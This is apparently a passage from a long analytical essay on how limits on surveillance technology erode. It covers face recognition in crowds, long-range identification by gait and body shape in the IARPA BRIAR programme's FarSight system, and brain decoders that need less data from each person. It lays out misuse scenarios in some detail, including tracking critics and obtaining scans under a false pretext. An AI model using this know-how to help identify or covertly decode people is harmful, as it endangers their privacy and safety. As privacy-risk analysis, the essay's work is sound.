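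NIST tests programs without looking inside them, so its results can't show how much of the gain since 2015 came from each cause. Some of the 2015 entries may already have used convolutional networks. If so, less of the gain came from the switch to them, and part of it came from more data, larger networks and better training.

Video also became more useful. In 2002, Phillips and colleagues found that video gave no better recognition than still pictures. In the 2024 round, developers could have their programs pick the clearest frames of a person or combine several. A person who looks at the floor for most of a clip but glances up once may then be recognisable from that glance.

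### What an observer could have foreseen

An observer in 2001 could not have predicted this route. Banks were already using convolutional networks to read handwritten cheques, but few people expected these networks to take over face recognition, and the photographs they would be trained on did not exist yet. By 2009 those photographs were accumulating on social networks, and an alert observer could have guessed that somebody would use them for training. The success of convolutional networks would still have surprised most specialists.

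It was much easier to foresee that face recognition would improve than to foresee how. Between the vendor tests of 2000 and 2002, errors on comparable indoor pictures fell by half. By 2009, the improvement on visa photographs between 2002 and 2006 was also public. Phillips and colleagues had called outdoor recognition "a research challenge area", pointing researchers to the next problem, and they hoped their test would stimulate research as FERET had in the 1990s.

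There was also plenty of demand for a recogniser that worked on people who were not posing. The sponsors and supporters of the 2002 test included the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration service, which had obvious uses for one. In a poll taken just after the attacks of September 2001, 86% of respondents favoured using face recognition to scan for suspected terrorists at public events and elsewhere (cited in Bowyer, 2004). Six months later, 81% still favoured it.

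The hardest thing to predict was when face recognition would work on crowds. The trend in posed photographs suggested too early a date. In 2010 the best program wrongly rejected only 0.3% of genuine visa pairs, but five years later the best one still missed 35% of people on the concourse. Anyone who concluded from the 2015 results that crowds were a different kind of problem would have been proved too pessimistic within nine years.

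A team that relies on the persistence premise is claiming that no route around the current limits will be found in time. In 2001 nobody had good grounds for that claim, even though nobody could name such a route. The team could have defended the weaker claim that secret tracking across a city was probably more than ten years away, which would have been roughly right. Whether that would have justified publication depends on how long the harm stays possible, and governments still have critics they could use such tracking against.

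### Police use in 2026

Most of the wrongful arrests described earlier followed a search run after a crime, and so did Christopher Gatlin's. The picture used in his case was grainy and showed a hooded, partly hidden face, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A low miss rate on NIST's concourse is weak evidence of how well software can match a picture like that. Live use, in which software checks people as they walk past, depends more directly on the limit that NIST measured.

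China's police have gone further than Tampa's did. The New York Times' *A Surveillance Net Blankets China’s Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* describes how the authorities were connecting face recognition cameras to phone scanners and to databases of faces and fingerprints. Once complete, the system could help police identify people on the street and find out whom they were meeting. According to the newspaper, authorities elsewhere, including in the United States, follow terrorists and drug dealers with some of these methods, but Chinese cities want to use them on everybody.

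The NIST figures can be used to estimate roughly how many officers a police force would need to run such a system in 2026 if it bought software as good as the best of 2024. On the concourse, that software missed 5% of enrolled people and raised ten false alarms over at least 20 hours of video, in which an earlier program had picked out more than 17,000 faces. If a city had 1,000 equally well-placed cameras, each running 20 hours a day, the force would get at most about 10,000 false alarms a day. If an officer needed a minute to dismiss each one, about 21 officers on eight-hour shifts could handle them all. According to the ACLU, the false alarms at Logan airport had kept two people busy at a single workstation.

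## Recognition at long range, from above and without a face

The cameras on NIST's concourse could capture people's faces, but a camera on a drone may capture little more than hair and shoulders. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* that drones can fly high enough to watch people unnoticed. They describe Gorgon Stare, an American military system from 2011 whose 368 cameras could cover an area of ten by ten kilometres at about 15 centimetres per pixel. At that resolution a person's shoulders are about three pixels wide, which may be enough to follow someone down a street but not to identify them.

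US intelligence agencies wanted to identify people from drones but had "hit a wall" with face recognition, according to Nextgov's *Intel Agencies Seek to Perfect Biometric Recognition from Drones* (2020). Face recognition depended on lighting and camera position, which are almost impossible to control from far away. The agencies kept working on faces but also began to fund software that recognises people by their build and gait.

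A limit can therefore also fail to protect because somebody reaches the same goal with another signal, even if face recognition still fails from above, as its developers said it would. The persistence premise has to cover every signal a misuser could use, so a correct forecast about faces is not enough to support it.

### The BRIAR programme

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran this work as a programme called BRIAR. In *Biometric Recognition & Identification at Altitude & Range (BRIAR)*, a briefing for possible bidders, Ericson (2020) said that relying on face recognition alone was one of the things holding the agencies back. The formal call for proposals, IARPA's *Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR) Program* (2020), asked for software that could identify people from up to 1,000 metres away and from up to 50 degrees above. It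 referred to "expanding the range of conditions" in which identification works, so the programme's purpose was to extend that range.

By 2003, the year the Tampa police gave up on face recognition, there was evidence that bodies differ enough to identify people. A NIST study from that year, cited in Ericson's slides, described each person by 12 body measurements taken from three-dimensional scans. Even with simulated measurement errors of about 9 millimetres, a program ranked the right person first about 83% of the time in a gallery of 3,400. But those people had posed for a body scanner, and nobody could measure a passer-by so precisely from a rooftop. In 2020, Ericson still described gait research as confined to close range and mostly to indoor settings, and blamed slow progress at long range on a lack of training data.

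IARPA set targets for three phases. By the end of the third, a system was to miss no more than 20% of enrolled people at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, in a gallery of 1,000. The corresponding target for the face alone was a miss rate of 50%, so IARPA expected systems to reach the lower rate by also using the rest of the body. It chose the targets partly by what government users would find useful, and they therefore roughly indicate the minimum performance those users need.

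The work began in November 2021 and was due to last 48 months, according to IARPA's *BRIAR Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range* (2025). Much of it consisted of filming volunteers. *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* describes volunteers walking around a ten-metre square outdoors, pretending to take phone calls, stacking boxes and passing a backpack around. Cameras on the ground, on rooftops and on drones filmed them from up to 500 metres away in Tennessee and 720 metres away near Chicago. Other scenes took place on an indoor mock street. With footage from the competing research teams, the programme had training material on 3,194 people, in about 211,000 videos and 665,000 still pictures.

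*Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* accepts that the possible misuses are as wide-ranging as the benefits, and relies on restricting access to the data, which requires approval from the government sponsor. It does not argue that a narrow operating range protects against misuse, which would make little sense for a project meant to widen that range.

*Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024) evaluates five systems on video shot from up to 500 metres away and up to 30 degrees above, and treats identification from clips with no full view of the face as a separate task.

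### How FarSight works

By 2025 two teams remained in the programme. One, led by Michigan State University, built a system called FarSight, which takes a video clip and scores how well each person in it matches each person in the gallery. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in detail.

FarSight first uses one program to detect bodies and faces and pair each face with its body. That program sometimes misclassified objects such as traffic cones as people, so FarSight keeps a detection only if a second program also detects a body there. A tracker then follows each person from frame to frame. Trackers tend to swap labels when one person walks in front of another, which would mix two people's walks into one record. FarSight therefore stores each person's appearance from earlier in the clip and uses it to correct the labels afterwards.

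Next it repairs the faces. Air at different temperatures bends light differently, so video from far away shimmers and blurs. The team took clean pictures and videos, added simulated turbulence, and trained a network to undo it. The danger is that such a network invents details, so that a repaired face looks sharp but no longer resembles its owner. The team therefore trained the network further with a penalty that has two parts:

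λ · (change from the original repair) + (recognition error).

The first part, weighted by λ, keeps the pictures realistic by holding the network close to its earlier output. The second part grows when a face recogniser has difficulty identifying the face. FarSight also skips the repair when a separate program predicts that it will not help.

Repair helped little, cutting the miss rate for faces from 52.4% to 49.9% on an earlier version of the test. Recognition at a distance would not have improved much if it had depended on cleaning up images of faces.

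Three separate networks then turn the face, the gait and the body shape into lists of numbers, much as the face recognisers in the last section do. The face network receives the positions of points such as the eyes and mouth, which helps it handle tilted or badly cropped faces.

The gait network works quite differently from older ones. Most earlier programs first reduced a walking person to a silhouette or a stick figure. FarSight passes the full-colour frames through DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model that learned from a huge collection of unlabelled pictures and was not made for recognising people. Smaller layers on top of it remove the background and smooth away fine texture, leaving mainly the outline of the body and the position of the limbs. They then learn which patterns in these distinguish one person from another. (The network still sees the whole body, so it may recognise some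 people partly by their build.)

For body shape, the team used CLIP, a general-purpose model that links pictures with text. CLIP labels the people in the training pictures with words such as "muscular" or "slender", and the body-shape network learns to match these descriptions. This makes the network rely more on features that stay the same when somebody changes clothes.

Finally, FarSight combines the three scores. It estimates the quality of the face picture as a number w between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the final score is

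w · A + (1 − w) · B,

where A comes from a small network that relies mostly on the face, and B from one that relies more on gait and body shape. Suppose Ann is walking far from the camera, and her own gallery entry gets A = 0.3 because her face is a blur, but B = 0.8. If FarSight correctly gives the face a quality of 0.1, the final score is 0.75. If it wrongly gave the face a quality of 0.9, the score would be 0.35, and the bad face picture would spoil a good match.

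### Gains over the earlier version

Liu and colleagues compared FarSight with the version they had presented about a year earlier. They used clips of 424 people filmed from far away or from above, and searched two galleries of about 880 people each. The miss rates in the table were measured at a false alarm rate of 1%. "Unusable" means the face was hidden, too small or otherwise of little use.

| Signal | Face in the clip | Right person in top 20, old | Right person in top 20, new | Miss rate, old | Miss rate, new |
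|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Visible | 63.6% | 80.0% | 69.7% | 57.1% |
| Gait | Visible | 49.5% | 93.2% | 96.7% | 75.9% |
| Body shape | Visible | 54.9% | 82.9% | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| All three | Visible | 77.7% | 95.5% | 79.2% | 44.9% |
| Face | Unusable | 26.6% | 42.9% | 88.8% | 82.5% |
| Gait | Unusable | 48.6% | 90.6% | 97.6% | 78.3% |
| Body shape | Unusable | 50.7% | 79.1% | 98.7% | 86.6% |
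| All three | Unusable | 62.0% | 91.0% | 91.1% | 69.3% |

Adding gait and body shape to face recognition made the old version less accurate but the new version more accurate. With faces visible, the old version missed 69.7% of people using the face alone and 79.2% using all three signals. In the new version, the combination missed 44.9%, which is 12 points better than the face alone. From the old results, a reader could reasonably have concluded that gait and body shape were useless for this purpose.

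Gait recognition improved most: with faces visible, the share of searches that put the right person in the top 20 rose from 49.5% to 93.2%. Liu and colleagues credit the new network built on DINOv2, but they did not test how much of the gain came from DINOv2 rather than other changes, such as the training data. If they are right, a large part of the limit on gait recognition disappeared because researchers elsewhere had built a better general-purpose image model.

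### Top-20 lists and open searches

The same gait network ranked the right person in the top 20 in 93.2% of searches but missed 75.9% of people in the other test, which had very different requirements.

In the top-20 test, the person is always in the gallery and the program returns 20 names. IARPA says a human typically reviews such a list. With 880 people in the gallery, the program only has to rank the right person in the top 2.3%. A signal doesn't have to be distinctive to do that. For example, knowing that someone is tall, heavy and slightly stooped rules out most people, although it doesn't identify anyone.

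In an open search, the person may not be in the gallery, in which case the program should return no match. The program compares a stranger with all 880 people in the gallery, and each comparison could cause a false alarm. To keep the false alarm rate for the whole search at 1%, the chance of a false alarm in each comparison has to be about 1 in 88,000 (0.01 divided by 880, if the comparisons are independent). The right person must also score above the threshold that achieves this rate. If the threshold is 0.8 and Ann's own entry scores 0.62, the search counts as a miss even if her entry ranks first.

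FarSight's results against IARPA's targets show the same split. With faces visible, it put the right person in the top 20 in 95.5% of searches, close to the final target of 98%. Its open-search miss rate of 44.9%, at a false alarm rate of 1%, was enough only for the first-phase target of 50%. The final target was 20% with fewer than a third as many false alarms. (The galleries differ somewhat, so these comparisons are rough.)

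The measure that matters depends on the misuse. Suppose a company has distant video of an employee meeting a journalist in a car park, and wants to know which of its 800 employees it was. The company knows the person is in its gallery, and it can check 20 names against work schedules. A system like FarSight may already be good enough for this, if the company has suitable video of its staff.

A government that wants to follow its critics across a city needs an open search. With faces unusable and a false alarm rate of 1%, FarSight would find about three in ten of them at each sighting. Seeing each critic several times would improve its chances. If sightings were independent, five would give an 84% chance of at least one correct alarm (1 − 0.693⁵). But they are not independent, since somebody whose walk is hard to recognise in one clip will often be hard to recognise in the next. More sightings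 would also produce more false alarms.

A top-20 list is also dangerous because it contains 20 names even when the right person is not in the gallery. An officer with a list from a face search can at least compare the faces. If the software matched people by their walk because no face was visible, the officer may have little to check the names against, and the wrongful arrests described earlier suggest that some officers would act on the list anyway.

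### NIST's results at long range

NIST also tested software on BRIAR footage. Liu and colleagues report that, at a false alarm rate of 1%, FarSight missed 32% of people, the other remaining BRIAR team's system missed 54%, and two commercial programs missed 53% and 66%.

This large lead is weaker evidence about gait than it might seem. According to Liu and colleagues, NIST enrolled each person from a single frontal photograph. A photograph does not show how somebody walks, so FarSight probably had to rely on the face and perhaps the body shape.

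The test conditions may also have favoured Michigan State's system. Hom and colleagues report that NIST ran the programs in its video test on ordinary processors, with strict time limits and without the graphics chips that large networks normally use. Michigan State is not among the developers they list, and its system came through BRIAR. If NIST let that system use graphics chips, the commercial programs were at a disadvantage.

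The galleries were also small, averaging 559 people. FarSight would probably do worse with a national database, as the best program of 2015 did with a larger gallery.

NIST did use a gallery of 48,000 for cooperative people. Hom and colleagues report that face recognition with a long lens was possible at 300 metres, even through strong turbulence, but became much less accurate at 650 metres and beyond. The portrait team's kind of subject can therefore be recognised from much farther away than a passport office needs. Someone who happens to be looking towards a distant camera, without knowing it is there, may give it much the same picture as a cooperative subject would.

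### Iris recognition at a distance

The iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, is another possible substitute for the face. Its fine texture differs even between identical twins, but early commercial scanners only worked within about half a metre of the eye. In 2006, engineers at the Sarnoff Corporation read the irises of people walking through a portal about three metres from the cameras. By 2015, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University could read irises from about 12 metres.

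That is far enough to read a driver's irises from a police car, but not a pedestrian's from a drone. In the BRIAR footage, people's eyes are 15 to 100 pixels apart. An iris is about a fifth of that distance across, so it would span 3 to 20 pixels, while iris recognition normally needs a hundred or more. Most iris systems also use near-infrared light, and IARPA limited BRIAR to visible light.

### What remains out of reach in 2026

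In *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 volunteers from up to 100 metres away, in two sessions several weeks apart, and tested existing face and gait recognition programs on the footage. They enrolled the faces with ordinary mobile phones, as a traveller might before a trip.

The face results depended almost entirely on whether the camera had an optical zoom. The volunteers stopped and faced a camera on the third floor. With the zoom, the programs failed to match 0.4% to 1.8% of the pictures, at a threshold meant to accept 1% of impostors. Without it, a face was only about 18 pixels wide, and the programs did little better than guessing. Even the best program was wrong 36.7% of the time at the setting where misses and false matches are equally common, compared with 50% for guessing. From the ground floor, also without zoom, the best programs matched about 80% correctly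 when they combined 40 frames.

Gait recognition performed poorly. The best program at identifying people by their normal walk averaged 27% accuracy from the third floor and 29% from the ground. A newer relative of FarSight's gait network, also built on DINOv2, averaged only 9% and 3%. Random guessing among 70 people would be right about 1.4% of the time.

Differences in training data probably explain much of the gap between these results and FarSight's 93.2%. Komaty and colleagues used the released programs without retraining them on the new scenes. The Michigan State team trained FarSight on video from the same kinds of places and cameras as its test video. In a separate experiment, the team trained a version on only 228 people from one part of the BRIAR data. When tested on 109 other people from that part, this version put the right person in the top five in 96.6% of searches, although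 the gallery was small. Somebody who wanted to use gait recognition in a particular square might therefore first need to film a few hundred people there or somewhere similar, which a police force could do fairly easily but a stalker would find difficult.

Building the gallery is a bigger obstacle. The BRIAR galleries held about 11 videos and 90 photographs per person, including indoor recordings made for the purpose. Clearview AI could build its face gallery from photographs people had posted online, but far fewer people have posted clear videos of themselves walking. Komaty and colleagues consider high-quality gait enrolment not feasible in practice for travellers who register from home, and suggest using ordinary surveillance footage instead. The programs failed in their own tests, which enrolled each person from one session of normal walking.

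Speed is another limit. FarSight processed seven frames of ordinary high-definition video a second, while IARPA had asked for 30 on hardware costing at most $10,000. The shortfall matters for live tracking but hardly at all for searching recordings overnight.

It is also unclear how well gait recognition works on people who are trying to evade it. Covering the face gives less protection if software can recognise the body, but people can also change how they walk. Ericson lists clothing, shoes, the ground and a person's health among the things that can interfere with gait recognition. Komaty and colleagues had their volunteers change jackets, carry bags and pretend to make phone calls, but did not ask anyone to disguise their walk.

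## Brain decoders and the need for a willing subject

A team at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether people in a brain scanner could deliberately stop a program from turning their scans into text, and found that they could.

Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2022) summarised their results for a conference in *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, and published the full paper in *Nature Neuroscience* in May 2023. They concluded that the decoder needs a cooperative subject. They tested this limit instead of assuming it, so later work on brain decoding shows how long a limit can last when it starts with good evidence.

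### How the language decoder works

The decoder uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow in the brain as a stand-in for the activity of neurons. Freeman (2023), in *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*, explains that this signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so a single brain image can reflect more than 20 words, which can't be read off one at a time.

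Tang's team got around this by guessing phrases and checking each guess against the scan. Checking a guess required an encoding model, which predicts how a particular person's brain will respond to a given text. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) reports that three people each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in a scanner. A language model turned the words they heard into numbers that represent meaning. The team fitted the encoding model to predict the activity in each voxel (a small block of the brain) from those numbers.

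To decode a new scan, the language model proposes several ways the text could continue, and the encoding model predicts the brain response that each would produce. The decoder keeps the continuations whose predictions best match the actual scan, and repeats the process from there. In symbols, for a text w and a recording r, it looks for the text that makes P(w | r) as large as possible, where

P(w | r) ∝ P(r | w) · P(w).

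P(w) is how plausible the text is as English and comes from the language model. P(r | w) is how well the text explains the recording and comes from the encoding model. Only P(r | w) depends on whose brain is in the scanner, and learning it required the 16 hours of stories.

The decoder's output is a paraphrase. When one person heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". UT Austin's announcement, *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), says the text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. The decoder also described events in silent films that people watched. When people imagined telling one of five short stories, the researchers could identify the story from its output.

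### The privacy tests

Tang and colleagues ran two tests of whether the decoder needs a person's cooperation. In one, they used decoders trained on other people's scans. These did much worse than decoders trained on the person's own scans and produced text that UT Austin calls unintelligible.

They also asked people whose decoders already worked to resist. While a story played, these people named and imagined animals or silently told themselves a different story, and the decoder could no longer recover the story they were hearing. Science News Explores' *Neuroscientists use brain scans to decode people's thoughts* also lists doing maths problems as a tactic. Another experiment helps explain why such tactics work. When two speakers talked at once, the decoder reconstructed only the one the listener was attending to, so it depends on what people think about, not just on what they hear.

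In a later paper, Tang and Huth wrote that the result showed that cooperation "is required both to train and apply semantic decoders". The evidence came from very few people, and they were very willing subjects, since according to NIH they were members of the lab.

The university claimed more in its announcement than the tests had shown. It answered "No" to the questions of whether an authoritarian regime could use the decoder on political prisoners without their knowing and whether anyone could skip the training. The tests had ruled out only one way of skipping the training, which was to use another person's decoder unchanged. Tang was more careful, telling reporters that "this could all change as technology gets better", and he wanted policies to protect mental privacy while the technology was still at an early stage. So the team had evidence for the range premise but did not claim the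 persistence premise.

Cooperation here means that the person supplies training data, lies still in a scanner, and does not resist while the decoder runs. Researchers can remove one of these requirements without removing the others.

### Training data for decoding language

The need for many hours of data from each person did not last long, and it was two members of the same team who reduced it. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, moved decoders from one brain to another. They trained decoders on "reference" participants, who had each listened to ten hours of stories. A new person then heard some of the stories, or watched some of the silent films, that the reference participants had also heard or watched. From these shared recordings the researchers fitted a converter, a set of linear formulas that predict the reference brain's activity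 from the new one's:

activity of reference voxel j ≈ Σᵢ cᵢⱼ · (activity of new voxel i).

If a spot in the new brain and a spot in the reference brain both respond whenever a character gets angry, the converter gives that pair a large weight. Once fitted, the converter translates any new scan into the activity the reference brain would probably have shown, and the reference decoder turns that activity into text. The new person's recordings only have to show which parts of the two brains correspond, because the reference participants' ten hours of recordings have already shown how activity relates to meaning.

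Tang and Huth tested this on three people, treating each in turn as the new person. With 70 minutes of shared stories, the decoded text matched the real story 9.2 standard deviations better than chance. With 70 minutes of silent films, it scored 8.3. A decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data scored 15.3, so about an hour of scanning was enough to reach more than half that score.

The journal version came out in February 2025. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* gives an example from a decoder the team had adapted using films alone. For a story about a waitress at an ice cream parlour who didn't want to stay there, the decoder produced "I was at a job I thought was boring".

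Tang and Huth adapted the converter from a method that other researchers had used since 2015 to move picture decoders between people. In 2023, a reviewer who knew that work could have guessed that the need for 16 hours of data was the part of the limit most likely to disappear.

The result with silent films also changes what cooperation means, because someone can now supply the training data for a language decoder without hearing or reading a word. Tang and Huth warn that this can "obscure the relationship" between the data people give and what others can decode with it. A volunteer in a film-viewing study would have no reason to suspect that the scans could help somebody decode language from their brain.

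The amount of data needed from each person may fall further. Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, used as little as 24 minutes of stories or 20 minutes of silent film from each new person to map which concepts each part of the brain responds to. They did not decode any text, but their maps come from the same kind of encoding model that the 2023 decoder needed 16 hours of data to fit. The maps made with 24 minutes of stories captured most of the detail in maps made from five hours of the person's own data.

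Other results suggest that data from other people cannot easily replace a person's own. Jalouzot, Thual and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants*, trained networks to pick out the passage a person was hearing from about 2,000 candidates. The right passage was among the network's top ten guesses 27% of the time with 13.5 hours of training data per person, and 6% of the time with about four hours. Accuracy was still rising at 13.5 hours. Adding data from up to seven other people did not help, and it made some of the larger networks worse.

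This conflicts with Tang and Huth's results less than it seems to. In their 2026 study, the advantage of borrowing from other people shrank as the new person supplied more story data, but remained after three hours. Jalouzot and colleagues gave every person hours of their own data, so there was less to gain from borrowing. They limit their conclusion to studies of this size and think a much larger group might change it. A misuser is likely to have little data from the target, so Tang and Huth's experiments are the better guide to misuse.

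In October 2026, Guo, Hu and colleagues published a larger study, *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, which analysed scans of 227 people who heard or read Chinese, English or French. Their system beat the 2023 method on every dataset they tested. Decoders trained on Chinese speakers could also identify which of 12 short passages French speakers were hearing better than an untrained network could. This suggests that much of the relation between brain activity and meaning is common to people who don't share a language. But picking one passage out of 12 is far easier than writing out what someone hears, and the system still contains a separate set of fitted numbers for each person.

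*MindAlign* (Liu, Kobayashi and Nishida, 2026) studies inner speech using brain scans of people silently describing a picture. Part of the decoder works across people, but it too needs an alignment fitted to each person. The language model that writes the text also receives visual context, so some of its output may not come from the brain.

### Training data for decoding pictures

Decoders of pictures that people are looking at have gone further, and some need no training data from the new person. This is difficult because brains differ so much. *The Pictorial Cortex* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that one person's responses to two different pictures look more alike than two people's responses to the same picture.

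In *ZEBRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by training two parts of a network against each other. One part predicts whose brain a scan came from. The other turns the scan into features and is trained to make that prediction fail, so it has to drop whatever is specific to the individual. Further training ties the remaining features to the content of the picture. They trained the system on seven people and tested it on an eighth.

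ZEBRA's reconstructions had an average pixel correlation of 0.131 with the real pictures across four test people, compared with 0.057 for an earlier method used in the same way and 0.229 for a decoder trained on the test person's own scans. On structural similarity, ZEBRA equalled that decoder at 0.375. This is a real gain, but the reconstructions are still rough, and the researchers averaged three viewings of each picture to get a cleaner signal. Huo and colleagues built their own system on scans of 219 people. In January 2026, three months after ZEBRA, they still called decoding without any data from the new person "largely unsolved".

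Decoders that use a little data from the new person can be quite accurate. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) describes BrainCoDec, which doesn't need retraining for a new person but still requires them to look at about 200 pictures in a scanner. From these examples, the network estimates what each voxel responds to, then uses those estimates to infer the picture from the voxels' activity. It picked the right picture out of 907 in 22.7% of cases and had it among its top five in 54.0%. It also worked on data from a different scanner.

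These 200 examples are labelled, meaning the experimenters know which picture produced each response. In *CHORUS*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) worked without such labels, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They found that a new person's response to a picture resembles the average response of nine other people more than it resembles any one person's response, because individual quirks cancel out in the average. Most of the remaining difference is a shift and a rotation in the space of features, which a program can estimate from a batch of unlabelled responses.

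Without this calibration step, two versions of the system picked the right picture out of 200 in 28.2% and 36.6% of cases. With it, they did so in 78.4% and 73.4%. But the calibration relies on knowing the 200 candidate pictures and on assuming that each response in the batch belongs to a different one. An experimenter who controls the screen already knows this, so the method mostly reveals which picture on a known list someone was looking at, and a spy could not yet use it to see what a stranger sees on the street.

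| Work | What it decodes | Recording | Needed from the new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Language | fMRI | 16 hours of stories, labelled |
| Tang and Huth (2024) | Language | fMRI | About 70 minutes of stories or silent films, labelled |
| Liu and colleagues (MindAlign) | Inner speech about a picture | fMRI | Enough to fit an alignment |
| Wang and colleagues (ZEBRA) | Seen pictures | fMRI | No training data |
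| *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (BrainCoDec) | Seen pictures | fMRI | About 200 labelled pictures |
| Zuo and colleagues (CHORUS) | Seen pictures from a known list | EEG | A batch of unlabelled responses |

### The scanner

All the language decoders described here still need an fMRI scanner. Huth said in 2023 that training one required a person to spend up to 15 hours in the scanner, "being perfectly still" and paying attention. The converter reduces the training to about an hour, but the person must still lie in the scanner while the decoder runs.

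Tang and Huth want to move to portable equipment, mainly so that people who can no longer speak can use a decoder outside the laboratory. One candidate is functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures the same changes in blood flow as fMRI, but at lower resolution. To estimate how well it would work, the team blurred their fMRI scans. Freeman reports that decoding performance fell, "but not to zero". A blurred scan is only a rough substitute for a portable recording, so this is weak evidence that the scanner will become unnecessary.

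For seen pictures, CHORUS already works without a scanner. When Zuo and colleagues tried it on recordings from consumer-grade EEG equipment, though, it picked the right picture out of 200 in only 20.2% of cases. That is well above the 0.5% expected from guessing, but far below the 78.4% from the other dataset. (The two datasets also contain different people, so the cheaper equipment may not explain the whole difference.)

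Brain scans can also be reused long after they are recorded. Guo and colleagues reanalysed four public collections of recordings, and Huo and colleagues used resting scans of more than 40,000 people from UK Biobank, a large medical database, to teach their network what brain activity generally looks like. Huo and colleagues did not try to decode what those people had been thinking. But if someone later learns to do that, the people in the database will not have to be scanned again, much as passengers filmed in 2015 did not have to be filmed again.

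### Resistance

In the university's announcement of the newer language decoder, *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, Airhart (2025) reports that people can still resist it by thinking other thoughts, which makes the results unusable, but describes no new experiment on this. The claim is plausible because a converter cannot recover a story that has left no trace in the scan.

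The 2023 tests showed only that one decoder could not find the story while people were naming animals. The story may still have left a trace that a later decoder could find, as later face recognisers found people in NIST's old video. The sound of the story presumably still reaches the parts of the brain that handle hearing, whatever the person is thinking about. Tang and Huth's 2026 paper maps how those parts respond to sounds. A decoder that used those responses might be harder to resist, at least if it only had to choose between a few known recordings, but nobody seems to have tried this.

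Resisting also takes effort, and it is unclear how long a tired or frightened person could keep naming animals. Some of what they think about instead may show up in the output, since the decoder can pick up stories that people only imagine. People also need to know that their thoughts are being decoded before they can try to resist.

### Thoughts that nobody prompted

Most of the progress since 2023 has been in decoding what people see or hear. An interrogator usually knows what a prisoner is hearing, because the interrogator chose it, and wants to find out what the prisoner remembers or intends.

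*Seeing Without Seeing* compares published results for five decoders and finds a large drop in accuracy, between 5.9 and 26.1 percentage points, when people imagine a picture instead of seeing it. The decoders also rank differently on imagined pictures, so progress on seen pictures is a poor guide to progress on imagined ones. These figures come from separate studies, and the review treats them as a warning sign rather than a controlled comparison.

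Even this probably understates the difficulty. In every study that scored a reconstruction against an image, people were recalling a picture they had already seen, because the researchers needed something to compare the result with. None could score a picture someone had made up from an idea. All of those reconstructions also came from fMRI.

A weak brain signal is easy to overlook because the decoder's output still looks good. An image generator can produce a realistic picture from almost no information, just as a language model can write fluent sentences with no brain data. *Seeing Without Seeing* cites researchers who got convincing reconstructions from randomised brain data by generating many pictures and selecting the best. An interrogator could use such pictures to bluff a suspect, even one who resisted.

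### Force and deception

Suppose a security service puts a prisoner in a scanner to decode their thoughts as text. The prisoner can refuse to watch the film that would align the decoder, move their head, or think about animals. Any one of these may defeat the attempt, so the service has to overcome all of them. It now needs about an hour of the prisoner's attention instead of 16, which makes the job easier, but there is still no evidence that anyone can decode language from a person who refuses. In this case the limit that Tang and colleagues reported in 2023 still holds, although it now depends more on people's ability to resist, which they tested on only a few people.

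Suppose the service advertises a paid study of how people watch films. The volunteer lies still and pays attention because the study requires it, and sees no reason to resist. In 2023 the service would have had to persuade the volunteer to come back and listen to many hours of stories. By 2024 an hour of cartoons was enough for a decoder that recovers the gist of what the person hears, though the service would also need a scanner and some reference participants who had been scanned at length. The service would learn much less about the volunteer's private thoughts than about what they hear.

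## Which kinds of limit last

An interrogator using the 2023 language decoder would have needed a scanner, hours of brain recordings from the prisoner, and a prisoner who did not resist. Recordings from other people have since replaced most of those hours, but the interrogator would still need a scanner and a prisoner who does not resist.

A team that relies on the persistence premise therefore needs to know what would remove its limit. Most limits have one or more of these causes:

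| Cause of the limit | What would remove it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | A closer sensor or a different signal | Faces blurred by a kilometre of air |
| Information missing from the recording | A different recording | A passer-by who never looks up |
| Too little data | Collecting it, or borrowing it from other people | Hours of brain scans per person |
| Too little computing power | Money or patience | Recognising people live from a drone |
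| Engineering that nobody has done | Skilled work | Software that does the same job twice |
| Training data left out on purpose | Later training on that data | A genome model that never saw certain viruses |

### Limits that money removes

Shortages of data, computing power and engineering last until somebody pays to end them. The BRIAR programme, for example, dealt with a shortage of long-range footage by filming volunteers.

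FarSight runs at seven frames a second on one graphics card. Five cards would bring it to the 30 its sponsor wanted, if the work divides evenly between them. A police force could buy that many, though a stalker might not.

Some of FarSight's speed came from skilled work rather than hardware. Liu and colleagues noticed that its two detection programs prepared every frame separately, although both needed much the same preparation. Sharing that step and moving more of the work to the graphics card made detection five times faster, with no loss of accuracy. Anyone who timed the earlier version would have measured a limit caused largely by duplicated work.

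### A face at one kilometre

Physical limits look safer, because no software update changes the wavelength of light. Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, so each point of a scene becomes a small disc in the picture. By the usual rule, a lens of diameter D can separate two points at distance L if the gap between them is at least

s = 1.22 λL / D,

where λ is the wavelength. For green light (550 nanometres), a 10 cm lens and a distance of 1 km, s is 6.7 mm. An adult's pupils are about 63 mm apart, so the lens resolves about nine points between the eyes. A 30 cm lens resolves details of 2.2 mm, or about 28 points.

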